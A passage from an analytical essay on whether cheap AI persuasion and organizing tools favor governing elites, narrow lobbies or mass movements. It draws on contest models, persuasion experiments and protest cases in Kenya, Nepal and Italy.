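| k | Support needed for the semi-lock | Cost of getting there from 55% | Total expected gain | Gain from leaving opinion alone |
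|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 0.25 | 1.55 | 1.00 |
| 25 | 70% | 0.56 | 1.24 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.81 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Making the majority large enough to deter the rival is worthwhile when k is 100 or 25, which reverses the pull toward an even split. At k = 4, deterrence would require unanimous support and is no longer worthwhile. Below that, no majority is large enough. Similarly, in Kunievsky's longer simulations, broad majorities survive when persuasion is expensive, and opinion converges on an even split when persuasion is very cheap.

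Competition between parties may therefore protect large majorities for a while, but less so as persuasion gets cheaper. The public also might not have formed the protected majority by itself, since an elite may have paid to create it.

### How well the model fits real politics

Kunievsky assumed the shape of the cost function and chose the simulations' values of k and H to illustrate the mechanism, without fitting the model to data. Nobody knows whether k is closer to 100 or to 4 for a real government today, so the model can show which way incentives would move but not how far they have already moved.

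A rough check against the chatbot trial supports the assumption that large shifts are disproportionately expensive. At $74 each, persuading 10 percent of America's roughly 260 million adults, or 26 million people, would cost about $1.9 billion. But showing ads to half of all adults would yield an estimated 57,000 votes, only about 0.02 percent of the adult population. This suggests that chatbot ads alone could not deliver the 10-point shift in the example, although a government might also have schools and state television.

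The model also rests on the assumption that opinion stays where the elite moves it. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants five to ten months after their conversations, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9. If opinion reverts this quickly, the elite would do better to persuade people just before it needs their support than to pay to divide the public long before a decision. This weakens the argument about polarization but does not affect the final-period result.

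A bigger problem for the question of who gains is that only the governing elite can persuade anyone in Kunievsky's model. Kunievsky justifies this by assuming that whoever is in power has much more influence over opinion than the opposition. That may be realistic where the state runs the main broadcasters, but it makes the institutional advantage an assumption of the model rather than a result. The algebra would be the same if the persuader were ten firms or an activist cell with enough money.

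The model may understate what institutions can do, because every policy in it needs majority support. Industry lobbies can often win fights over regulation without that support. Governments can also use AI to monitor their opponents, which may help them stay in power whatever the public thinks.

In the model, people hold opinions but never organize, so they cannot campaign for their views, resist manipulation or punish an elite that attempts it. Suppose k = 25 and the elite needs a 15-point shift, which would cost 0.56 without organized opposition. If organized opponents could undo 6 points of any shift, the elite would have to aim for 21 points at a cost of 1.10, which is more than the policy is worth. AI could also let opponents spend less on that resistance.

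## The case that mass movements gain

The argument that mass movements gain starts with citizens who organize, whom Kunievsky's model leaves out. A mass movement is a numerical majority, or a large part of one, that has begun to act together. Ten firms can coordinate on a conference call, but ten million consumers have to find one another, learn what a rule would cost them, agree on a demand and act at the same time. If organizing costs $1 per member, a tool that cuts that cost by 90 percent saves the firms $9 and the consumers $9 million.

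*The Algorithmic Hand* (Peixoto, 2025) applies similar reasoning to AI. Peixoto, a visiting professor at the University of Southampton, thinks AI might make it easier for people to act together, which would make large groups harder for governments to ignore, but doesn't expect it to create commitment where there is none. Software could monitor legislative calendars and alert a movement when a few thousand calls might change a vote. It could also record who has done what, so that people who will help only if others do can see that others are helping. Peixoto calls these uses speculative and notes that none exists at scale.

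### When a campaign costs less than one person's stake

In the earlier example, a rule would give ten firms $10 million each and cost ten million consumers $20 each. If a campaign costs $1 million, that equals the combined losses of 50,000 consumers. If it costs $10,000, that equals the losses of 500. It is hard to get 50,000 strangers to split the cost, but 500 people could fit in one online chat, where they can see who has paid.

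A large group is also more likely to include a few people with unusual money or motivation. If winning costs the same however many people benefit, those few may be able to pay for everyone. *Paradox of Group Size* (Oliver and Marwell, 1988) used this point against Olson.

If the campaign costs $15, any consumer could fund all of it and come out $5 ahead. But each would gain more if someone else paid, a problem game theorists call the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose the consumers can't communicate and all pay with the same small probability. In equilibrium, each must be indifferent between paying, which nets $5, and waiting, which nets $20 if anyone else pays. That requires a 25 percent chance that someone else pays. With ten million consumers, this is also almost exactly the chance that the campaign happens.

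The same calculation for the firms gives very different numbers:

| Price of the campaign | Consumers whose combined stakes equal or exceed the price | Chance that at least one firm pays | Chance that at least one typical consumer pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | 50,000 | 92% | 0% |
| $10,000 | 500 | over 99.9% | 0% |
| $15 | 1 | nearly 100% | 25% |
| $1 | 1 | nearly 100% | 95% |

The firms were likely to act at any of these prices, so the price cut mostly helps the consumers. However, the price has to fall well below one person's stake before the consumers can count on someone volunteering. The consumers can talk to each other, though, and some people enjoy campaigning enough not to wait for someone else to do it. The bigger problem is that a $15 campaign may not be any good, and the firms can buy one too.

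### When larger groups win more often

The economists Esteban and Ray (2001), in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, worked out when numbers outweigh free riding. They used a contest model, in which each side's chance of winning depends on its share of the total effort. Each member of a group chooses an effort a, in hours or dollars, to maximize

(A₁ / A) × w − v(a)

where A₁ is the group's total effort, A is everyone's total effort, w is what the member gets if the group wins, and v(a) is the personal cost of the effort. Members of larger groups always contribute less each. The group's total may still rise, because there are more of them.

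Whether it rises depends partly on how quickly effort becomes more burdensome as a person works longer. Esteban and Ray measured this with α, the percentage by which the burden of one more hour rises when a person's hours rise by 1 percent. If the tenth hour is no more burdensome to a volunteer than the first, α is 0. If the burden of an extra hour rises in proportion to the hours already worked, α is 1 and the total burden grows with the square of the hours.

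It also depends on the prize. A 10 percent tariff is public within an industry, because each producer gets the same protection however many producers there are. An extra $1 billion for a health program is private, because more members means less for each. Call the public share of a member's benefit θ. Enlarging a group raises its chance of winning if

θ ≥ 1 − α

where α takes its lowest value if it varies with effort.

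Suppose α is 0.5, and a proposal would give each member of a group $50 worth of cleaner air plus an equal share of a $10,000 fund. With 100 members, each gets $100 from the fund, so the public share, the cleaner air, is one third of each member's benefit, and adding members lowers the group's chance of winning. With 1,000 members, each gets $10, the public share is five sixths, and adding members raises the group's chance of winning. The effect of adding members switches from negative to positive at 200 members.

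When α is above 1, larger groups win more often even if the prize is wholly private. According to the paper's abstract, a value of exactly 1 is also enough, but the formula then gives groups of every size the same chance of winning such a prize. Each member of a larger group expects a smaller payoff from a wholly private prize, even though the group wins more often, because the prize is split among more people.

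Esteban and Ray assumed that all groups compete for equally valuable prizes, but their equations can also describe the firms and consumers, whose prizes differ in value. If both sides have the same cost curve, the firms win almost every time when α is 0, 98 percent of the time when it is 0.5, 41 percent when it is 1, and less than 1 percent when it is 2.

These results are less encouraging for consumers than they look. When α is 1, each firm's effort costs it about $121,000, while the ten million consumers outdo the firms at a combined cost of less than $3. That is possible only because the first small amount of effort in the model is almost free. In real life, a consumer has to spend several minutes just finding out that the rule exists, and a purely self-interested person wouldn't bother.

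### What AI does to the cost of effort

Generative AI could bring real politics closer to the model by reducing those first few minutes. People who otherwise wouldn't take part might do so if a chatbot can tell them what a bill would cost them, draft a letter, and give them an address to send it to. This is probably the best theoretical reason to expect majorities to gain.

But the model also contains a reason to expect the opposite. A large group has an advantage because the cost of effort rises as each person does more, and a large group can divide the work among more people. Esteban and Ray argued that this cost rises fastest for people who contribute their own time, which is limited. They expected narrow lobbies to do better in fights among the rich, who can send money instead. Software lets a small group without much money get around the limit on its members' time too. The five activists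 from the earlier example couldn't run 1,000 online personas by hand, but a program could do it for them. In the model, AI has lowered the activists' α, so their opponents gain less from being more numerous.

AI can therefore help a majority get started but also make its size count for less. I expect the first effect to matter more in street protests, where people still have to turn up in person, and the second to matter more wherever text alone can pass for public support.

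### Protest without a central organization

Bennett and Segerberg (2012), in *The Logic of Connective Action*, questioned whether a large group needs an organization. In traditional collective action, a union or party recruits members and gets them to agree on a message. In connective action, people share their own versions of a simple theme, such as "We are the 99 percent", through networks they already have. Posting is partly rewarding in itself, because it lets people express themselves and get a response from friends, which reduces the need for the selective incentives that Olson thought large groups depended on.

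Generative AI suits this kind of politics because it lets people without artistic skill make their own version. *The First Mass Protest on Threads* (2026) analyzed 62,321 posts and 21,572 images from Taiwan's Bluebird movement. AI-generated images of birds, deer, toads and goblins helped rally people, but they were also used to attack political opponents, which the paper calls "cute toxicity".

### Chatbots and Kenya's finance bill

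The best-documented case of AI helping a mass movement comes from Kenya. On June 13, 2024, the software engineer Kelvin Onkundi announced Finance Bill GPT, a customized version of ChatGPT that answered questions about a bill full of unpopular tax increases. Onkundi had given it the bill and some news articles, according to Citizen Digital's *How custom ChatGPT tools became the new face of Kenyan civic education*. Semafor's *Kenyan protesters are using AI in their anti-government fight* (2024) reported that people could ask the chatbot how the bill would affect prices and get lawmakers' phone numbers from it. Other chatbots listed corruption cases involving politicians and described what lawmakers had said in parliament.

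Protests spread across the country, and on June 26 President William Ruto said he would not sign the bill. The government gave up tax increases worth about $2.67 billion. More than 50 people died in the unrest.

Nation's *When AI helped Gen Z take down the government* gives the chatbot Finance Bill GPT much of the credit for taking down Kenya's government, although President Ruto stayed in office. It reports that the chatbot answered over 50,000 questions within weeks, which is a lot for one programmer's project but few for a country of more than 50 million people. Global Voices' *Young Kenyans use technology to mobilize against finance bill amid disinformation surge* (2024) reports that a single live audio discussion on X drew over 100,000 participants.

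People did most of the work that reporters described. Volunteers explained the bill in TikTok videos in local languages and in sign language. More than 34,000 people gave about $232,000 toward medical and funeral costs, an average of about $7 each. Motorcycle taxi drivers offered free rides. Protesters also called and texted lawmakers so often that some phone batteries drained within 15 minutes, according to Global Voices' *How Kenyans are using AI during protests* (2025).

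The same article cites an analysis by NENDO, a research firm, of 25 million posts about the protests. Only 2.8 percent were original, while almost 90 percent were retweets. A shortage of new text evidently didn't hold the movement back, so a tool that writes more of it would have added little. The chatbots more plausibly contributed by helping people understand a difficult bill.

Government supporters also used AI. Networks of suspicious or paid accounts posted duplicate text and AI-generated images to drown out the protesters' hashtags. The state also had powers that AI could not give the protesters. On June 25, mobile data speeds fell by nearly 40 percent in three cities, and human rights monitors documented at least 82 abductions of critics.

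The next year offers a rough comparison. In 2025 the software developer Rose Njeri built a website that let people email objections to parliament's finance committee in a few clicks. The authorities arrested Njeri and charged her with cybercrime, but a court later threw out the charges. The committee rejected a plan to give the tax authority unrestricted access to taxpayers' data, but parliament passed that year's finance bill, and no mass protests against it took place. Better AI tools were available than in 2024, so having them isn't enough to produce a movement. People may have been less angry about the 2025 bill, or the deaths and abductions may have frightened them.

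None of this shows whether the 2024 protests would have succeeded without chatbots. Nobody has compared Kenyans who used Finance Bill GPT with similar people who didn't, and journalists are more likely to write about a movement's technology when the movement wins.

### Nepal's uprising

AI had an even smaller documented role in Nepal. Body and Data's *Media Monitoring of the GenZ Protest in Nepal* (2026) describes how, in the weeks before the protests, young people shared posts that contrasted the luxuries of politicians' children, or "Nepo Kids", with ordinary life. On September 4, 2025, the government banned more than two dozen social media apps. The ban initially missed Discord, a chat platform that organizers used to plan a march for September 8.

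One of them, Ayush Basyal, said in Nieman Reports' *Generation Discord* that his team had tried out memes on the chatbots ChatGPT and Perplexity to see which might catch on. The article describes no other use of AI. Police killed 19 protesters on the first day. Crowds grew on the second, arsonists burned parliament and the Supreme Court, and Prime Minister K.P. Sharma Oli resigned. By the end of the week more than 70 people had died.

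The ban and the killings explain the size of the crowds far better than a team's experiments with slogans. Protesters in Hong Kong and Belarus had also organized through Telegram, another messaging app, before ChatGPT existed. Nepal is good evidence that a scattered public can now mobilize within days, but very weak evidence that generative AI was the deciding factor.

Choosing a new leader proved harder than removing the old one. Activists debated candidates in a Discord chat of about 100,000 people, according to Reason's *Nepal's Socialist Government Banned Social Media, So Activists Plotted a Revolution*. They settled on Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, who became interim prime minister, but they needed the backing of the president and the army to put her in office. The Star's *How angry Gen Z kids sparked Asia's deadliest protest this year* (2025) questioned whether the protesters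 could turn their victory into lasting change.

### Mobilizing and organizing

The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci has long warned that digital tools let a movement grow before its members have learned to settle disagreements, negotiate or change tactics. Older movements had to develop those skills to stage a large march, so a big crowd was a sign that the organization could do other difficult things. A big crowd is much weaker evidence of that ability when it gathers in a week.

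*Rapid Mobilisation and Organisational Fragmentation* (Alvisi and Tesconi, 2026) traces how protests over wages and living costs in Italy grew on Telegram in October 2026. After the movement's WhatsApp community reached its membership limit, a single account created a national chat and 15 regional ones in 40 minutes. Ten days later, thousands of people demonstrated in several cities. Although the movement was large, six accounts formed the administrative core of the whole network.

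Clashes and looting followed some of the marches, and the movement split the next day. People in a rival chat accused the original organizers of tolerating racism and shutting others out of decisions. The rival chat gained over 9,500 members, but its last message came five days after it opened. Its administrators had urged people to move to Signal, an encrypted messaging app, so the group may have continued there. The original organizers rebuilt their national chat after losing access to the old one, and promoted nonviolent protest and a union's general strike. Of the users Alvisi and Tesconi could identify in either new chat, only about 7 percent appeared in both.

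The study did not examine whether the organizers used AI, but everyone in this case had a quick way to create chats and reach people. The movement lacked an accepted way to decide what it stood for, and it's not obvious how a language model would provide one.

In *AI and Practicing Democracy*, Lin and Ganz describe the slower organizing they teach: building relationships, telling stories, planning strategy, acting, and structuring a group so that its members become leaders who train others. People who have done this together are more likely to trust one another when the group has to make a hard choice. Lin and Ganz want AI to support this work rather than replace it. In their coaching, they used software to analyze team meetings, which can show, for example, that a "coordinator" is doing 80 percent of the talking. The team then has to discuss the problem, and that discussion builds trust.

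An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute shows how much time organizing a coalition can take. It describes ISAIAH, a Minnesota coalition that includes 46 Muslim centers and community organizations, 500 child care centers, churches, and rural and student groups. Its organizers meet for four hours every other Monday, or about 100 hours a year, and leaders from each constituency meet for three hours a month.

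In 2022 the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion, which outraged many of ISAIAH's progressive Christians and pleased many of its Muslim and rural members. The coalition's leaders talked it through and stayed together, whereas a group assembled online around a single demand would probably have split. The next year ISAIAH helped pass a major package of social legislation through a state senate with a one-vote majority. But this is only one coalition, an unusually successful one, and its former director is the main source for the story.

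According to the essay, AI could weaken such groups if campaigns send every voter a different message and never bring them together. It could also help members with different interests find common ground, as the statement-drafting model that Summerfield and colleagues described did for strangers. Peixoto worries that people who just follow software's instructions about whom to call and when will never learn to organize for themselves. He calls the result "mobilization without movement-building" and wants tactical decisions left to people.

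The political scientist Erica Chenoweth worries more that movements will ignore useful tools. In *The AI and Democracy Movements Workshop*, Chenoweth observed in early 2025 that movements had been slow to adopt generative AI while governments and companies had moved quickly. Activists mostly discussed AI as a surveillance threat, and many didn't know what it could do for them. Several organizations had begun offering training, including CANVAS, which teaches nonviolent resistance. Chenoweth also warned that the companies with the best technology might not share democracy movements' aims.

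Some large groups have another reason to hesitate to use AI. In August, Arria (2026) reported in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that union leaders who embraced AI were facing resistance from rank-and-file workers. A union may have to persuade members who fear losing their jobs to AI, while a trade association can adopt a tool without asking anyone whose job it threatens.

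Chenoweth's view is compatible with Lin and Ganz's if AI takes over chores such as translation, scheduling and reminders, and organizers spend the saved time with people. It is not known whether they would. The Knight Institute essay finds no developed research on how AI affects traditional democratic organizations. Researchers could study this by giving AI tools to a random half of a few hundred tenants' associations, then checking a year later how many in each half still met and how many had won anything from their landlords.

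## The case that cheap tools cancel out

A trade association, a political party and a tenants' group can all rent the same language model at about the same price. On this view, if each of them uses it to send ten times as many messages, the amount of campaigning increases but none gains an advantage over the others, so AI doesn't change who wins.

The argument that opposing AI campaigns cancel out has different practical implications from the claim that AI campaigning doesn't work very well, though the two are easy to confuse. A group can safely ignore AI if it persuades hardly anyone, but if AI works and the two sides' efforts offset each other, a group that ignores it will start losing.

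### Researchers who think the fears are overstated

Most skeptics argue that AI does little. In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) reviewed evidence from the 2023 and 2024 elections and concluded that people had overestimated AI's influence on the results. They first argue that voters already receive more campaign material than they can read. They also argue that the people who read false stories online have mostly gone looking for them, so producing more stories matters only if some of these readers wanted more than they could find.

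Even messages that reach people rarely change their minds. Simon and Altay cite an experiment in which 1.7 million persuadable voters saw an average of 754 political ads each over eight months, with minimal effect.

They held this view before the elections they reviewed. In *Misinformation reloaded?*, published in 2023, they and Hugo Mercier called concerns about AI misinformation overblown. After a study by the UK's AI Security Institute found that chatbots could be persuasive, Simon replied in Transformer's *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy* that the institute had paid people to talk to the chatbots, and that AI's effect on elections would probably remain limited.

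In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade*, Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) also think the effects will probably be smaller than feared, because most people will go on reading little political news. But they expect larger effects for states that control how AI develops and for "lower-capacity actors", who can now produce material and monitor events that they previously lacked the staff for. That description fits a consumer group run by volunteers as well as a small activist cell.

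Some of this evidence is becoming outdated. The 2024 campaigns used much weaker models than today's, and Hackenburg and colleagues have since found that AI can out-persuade expert humans in text conversations. The point about attention has held up better, because even a more eloquent message can't persuade people who don't read it. Simon and Altay also acknowledge that the evidence rules out strong effects on elections but not subtle ones.

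AI's effects could cancel out even if it were very persuasive, as long as it worked equally well for both sides. *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) describes experiments in four countries in which chatbots moved voters in whichever direction the researchers chose. In Argentina's 2023 election, both major candidates used AI to make memes, flattering themselves and mocking each other.

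### Tullock's contest model

The economist Gordon Tullock published a simple model of such contests in 1980. Two sides compete for a prize worth V to each of them. Side 1 produces x₁ units of effort at a cost of c₁ each, and side 2 produces x₂ units at c₂ each. As in Esteban and Ray's model, each side's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so side 1's expected profit is

V × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂) − c₁x₁

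Each side adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it is expected to bring in. For side 1 this happens when

V × x₂ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₁

and for side 2 when

V × x₁ / (x₁ + x₂)² = c₂

Dividing the second equation by the first gives x₁ / x₂ = c₂ / c₁. A side that pays a third as much per unit therefore produces three times as much, and side 1 wins with probability

c₂ / (c₁ + c₂)

If both costs fall by the same percentage, this fraction does not change, so mathematically the two reductions cancel out. The equations also imply that c₁x₁ = c₂x₂, so the two sides always spend the same amount.

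Suppose an organized group and a majority are fighting over a rule worth $1.6 million to each side. A message costs the group $1 and the majority $3, because the majority has to find and organize scattered people before it can send anything.

| Who uses AI | Cost per message (group / majority) | Messages from the group | Messages from the majority | Each side's spending | Group's chance of winning |
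|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $1.00 / $3.00 | 300,000 | 100,000 | $300,000 | 75% |
| Both, and both costs fall 90% | $0.10 / $0.30 | 3,000,000 | 1,000,000 | $300,000 | 75% |
| Only the group | $0.10 / $3.00 | 499,000 | 17,000 | $50,000 | 97% |
| Only the majority | $1.00 / $0.30 | 284,000 | 947,000 | $284,000 | 23% |
| Both, and both costs fall to $0.10 | $0.10 / $0.10 | 4,000,000 | 4,000,000 | $400,000 | 50% |

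When both costs fall by 90 percent, each side still spends its $300,000 but sends ten times as many messages, which recipients then have to read. *Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) reaches a similar result in a model of the academic job market. A professor who uses AI to raise a research assistant's output makes every other assistant look less productive, so the others have to adopt it to keep their relative standing.

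When only the group adopts AI, the majority cuts its output from 100,000 messages to 17,000, although its costs haven't changed. Each message now adds so little to its chance of winning that most are not worth sending. An observer could easily mistake this drop for a loss of interest.

If the group's cost falls by 90 percent, the majority's has to fall by about 97 percent for the contest to be even. This could happen if AI is especially good at the organizing work that made the majority's messages expensive, as proponents of the mass-movement view hope.

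### How far the result extends

*Generalized Multidimensional Contests with Asymmetric Players* (Fan, Kuang and Lu, 2026) uses a more general version in which a number r sets how strongly extra effort affects the outcome. Side 1's chance of winning is then c₂ʳ / (c₁ʳ + c₂ʳ). With r = 0.5, the group in the example wins 63 percent of the time rather than 75 percent, and equal percentage cuts in both sides' costs still leave those odds unchanged.

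But AI might change r itself. If officials respond to a flood of machine-written messages by giving all messages less weight, r falls, which helps the side with the higher costs.

An equal percentage cut in everyone's costs also cancels out when there are more than two sides, though some sides may not take part. Suppose two rival industry groups, with costs of $1 and $1.50, want different versions of a rule, and the majority, with a cost of $3, wants neither. All three value winning equally. According to the formulas in *Incentive Design in Competitive Resource Allocation* (Díaz-García, Paarporn and Marden, 2026), the majority stays out of the contest because its cost is higher than the other two combined. Cutting everyone's cost by 90 percent would not change that. If only the majority's cost fell, to $2, it would compete and win 11 percent of the time.

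The model treats each side as a single decision-maker with one budget, but a scattered majority has neither. The $3 price only roughly represents the free riding that Olson described. The two sides also rarely have equal stakes. When stakes differ, the chances of winning depend on each side's cost relative to the value of its prize, but equal percentage cuts in cost still cancel out.

### Unequal adoption

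The table shows how much depends on both sides adopting AI, which researchers can partly measure. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software on websites, emails and X posts from a dataset of 12,977 candidates for US office between 2023 and 2025. It flagged 7.6 percent of the text samples and 6.1 percent of the images. Incumbents scored about 20 percent lower than challengers on a measure of how much AI content a campaign produced. Campaign funds made little difference. A candidate with about $238,000 scored about 4 percent higher than one with about $20,000.

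So far, neither wealth nor office seems to have given candidates a large lead in adoption. This fits Persily's expectation in *Misunderstanding AI's Democracy Problem* (2026) that AI will let challengers with little money compete with well-funded incumbents. Schneier on Security's *AI and the Future of American Politics* (2025) likewise predicted that AI would make the biggest difference for challengers in safe seats. But the adoption study did not test whether AI helped anyone win or cover lobby groups and their critics.

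The software also missed a lot of AI use. It found no AI content from 48 percent of the 129 candidates who had reported paying for AI tools. Many of the tools were for outreach or logistics, which might never show up on a website.

### Limited attention

Even if both sides adopt the same tool, their costs may not fall equally, because AI lowers the cost of writing messages much more than the cost of delivering them. Suppose half of the group's $1 goes to writing and half to delivery. If AI cuts the cost of writing by 90 percent, the group's total falls to 55 cents.

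If the majority was spending $2.50 of its $3 on work that AI can do just as cheaply, its cost falls to 75 cents and the group's chance of winning drops from 75 to 58 percent. If the majority was spending that $2.50 on reaching people, its cost falls only to $2.55 and the group's chance rises to 82 percent. The same software can help either side, depending on what each was paying for before.

Researchers can observe some of this from advertising prices and campaign budgets. Finding out who read an unpaid post is harder, since platforms hold most of that information.

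A flood of messages may also change whom people listen to. Simon and Altay point out that most people get political news from a few sources they trust, and suggest that AI content could make authentic material more valuable. That would help those with access to a trusted newspaper or broadcaster, who are more often established institutions than new activist groups.

### Unequal willingness to deceive

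Simon and Altay concede that cheaper production probably helps people who spread misinformation more than it helps reliable publishers. A news organization that publishes an AI error damages its reputation, while an anonymous account has little reputation to lose.

Being open about AI also has drawbacks. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 1,500 people in the UK each discussed a policy issue with a chatbot that argued for one side. Disclosing that the chatbot was meant to persuade them made it less persuasive. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (2026) found penalties both for using AI and for trying to persuade when people in the US and UK imagined a campaign contacting them.

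If disclosure made each of the majority's messages a quarter less effective, the majority would in effect be paying 40 cents per message instead of 30, and a group that disclosed nothing would win 80 percent of the time rather than 75. The group's advantage would be larger if the majority also refused to run fake accounts. If the majority's costs fell by only half, to $1.50, while the group's fell to 10 cents, the group would win 94 percent of the time.

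Concealment can also make persuasion less effective. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, two months of hidden persuasion changed opinions only about a tenth as much as one openly persuasive conversation.

In candidate races, hardly anyone seems to disclose using AI. Gueorguieva and colleagues checked 505 X posts with images that their software had flagged as AI-generated, and none carried a disclosure. Missing labels are easy to count, unlike well-hidden fake accounts.

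### An early lead that lasts

The model also assumes that both sides act at the same time. If the group adopts AI a year before the majority does, and officials decide during that year, the group wins 97 percent of the time. Once the majority catches up, the group's chance of winning falls back to 75 percent, but this helps the majority only if there is another contest.

The majority's delay hurts it for one year if officials reconsider the rule annually, but catching up doesn't help once they have approved a demolition or signed a 30-year contract. Similarly, the tools' effects don't cancel out between Kunievsky's rival elites, because whichever governs first can build a majority too large for the other to overturn.

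This condition is fairly easy to check because public records usually show when officials made a decision and whether anyone later reversed it. However, the date each side began using AI may be private.

### Decisions that depend on absolute volume

Cancellation preserves each side's share of the messages, but some procedures depend on the total number. Suppose an agency must hold a hearing if it receives more than 500,000 messages. The two sides in the example send a total of 400,000 without AI, which is too few to require a hearing, and 4 million with AI, which is enough. The group's share is 75 percent in both cases, but the hearing delays the rule, which helps whichever side prefers the status quo.

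A threshold can also help the weaker side. If a question needs 500,000 signatures to get on the ballot, and AI raises the number the majority can collect from 100,000 to 1 million, the majority gets its vote even though AI has also increased its opponents' capacity tenfold. This works only if AI helps real people sign, since election officials may check the names.

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (2026) describes a related problem. Many public services can handle only a limited number of requests, and people submit more when AI agents reduce the effort involved. This problem is separate from whether officials read more messages as stronger public support. The number of requests needed to trigger a procedure is usually set by law, so researchers can identify in advance many of the procedures that a flood could trigger.

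### How to recognize cancellation

Nobody can directly observe how hard it is for each side to send messages, but under the model, the ratio of messages reflects the difference between them. If AI's effects have cancelled out, both sides should send more messages in repeated contests of the same kind, while the ratio stays the same. In the example, 300,000 messages against 100,000 would become 3 million against 1 million. If only the group had adopted AI, the ratio would rise from 3 to 1 to 30 to 1. A ratio closer to 1 to 1 would suggest that the majority had gained more.

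Spending would be a poor guide, because in the model each side spends $300,000 both when neither has AI and when AI cuts their costs by the same percentage. Counting messages works only if researchers know who sent them. Otherwise, a group that sends a million messages under the names of ordinary citizens could make its own advantage look like renewed activity by the majority.

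## Can AI persuasion move enough people to matter?

How much a campaign gains from AI persuasion depends on how many people will talk to a chatbot, how much the conversation changes their views and how long the change lasts. Researchers have strong evidence that AI can change minds in a paid study, but they know much less about how many people would have the same conversation with a campaign's chatbot.

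### AI against champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran the most demanding test so far, four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed the policy by text with an AI model or a person who argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

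The researchers tried hard to find people who could persuade better than the AI. They held a four-round tournament among 1,154 online workers and kept the best 87. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the issues, and paid them for about eight hours of research. Finally, they hired 19 professional canvassers at £140 an hour, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. The best performers in each group won up to £1,000.

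| Persuaders | Number | Average shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points on average. After allowing for chance, none of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments matched it. Of the participants who had opposed a policy, 48 percent supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to people, depending on the group.

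In the fourth experiment, participants talked to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers, whose firm had raised over £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a non-political chat, the AI raised about 21 pence more per person and the canvassers about 7 pence more. The AI was over three times as effective, though nobody could give more than £1.

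### Why the AI won

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

To see whether people could catch up, the researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a coaching tool. It showed them how far each earlier conversation had moved the other person and what the AI would have said in their place. The debaters then made 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, an increase that could be due to chance.

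Limiting the AI to the coached debaters' speed and message length made much more difference, cutting its lead over them from 4.1 points to zero, give or take 1.7.

The limits on the speed and length of the AI's replies also cut its factual claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in how far opinions moved. But the researchers changed speed and length together and did not vary the number of claims alone, so some other feature of long, fast replies may also matter.

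Two large studies suggest that chatbots are more persuasive when they supply information. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (*Science*, 2025) found that long conversations packed with information shifted political attitudes the most. *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) tested chatbots that argued for election candidates. In one trial, telling the chatbot not to use facts or evidence cut its persuasiveness by about half, according to The Spokesman-Review.

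In the debater experiments, inaccurate claims persuaded people about as much as accurate ones, and participants could hardly tell them apart. A group that is careless with facts therefore loses little persuasive power, at least until someone checks its claims.

The AI's advantage may also be specific to text. On a doorstep or a phone call, nobody can deliver 300 words in a second.

### Elections, and how quickly the effect fades

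The *Nature* study is closer to a real campaign than studies of policy opinions are, because it covered the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. Likely Trump voters moved 3.9 points toward Kamala Harris on a 100-point scale after about six minutes with a chatbot that favored her, according to AEI, an American think tank. That was about four times the average effect of political ads tested in 2016 and 2020, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger.

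Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia cautioned that the effect might not carry over to real politics. It also quoted a commentary by Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who warned that models can spread more inaccuracies for one side than the other even when told to be truthful.

Four studies measured how much of the effect remained later:

| Study | Subject | Time after the conversation | Share of the effect left |
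|---|---|---|---|
| *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* | Social media (a side experiment) | 3 weeks | 60% |
| Chen and colleagues | Immigration | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Lin, Czarnek and colleagues | Candidates and a ballot measure | Over a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues | UK policies | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

The longest follow-up reached 2,782 people after a median of 10 months. By then the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a margin of error from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the charity experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on new donations about four and a half months later.

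The loss matters less when the decision comes soon after the persuasion. A campaign that talks to voters three weeks before an election might still have more than half of its gains on election day, but a campaign against a regulation that takes two years to write would have to keep persuading people throughout.

### Getting people to act

Campaigns also want people to sign petitions, donate and turn up. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 14,779 UK adults, some of whom talked to an AI that urged them to sign one of eight real petitions on subjects including nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates. The conversations raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the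 first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

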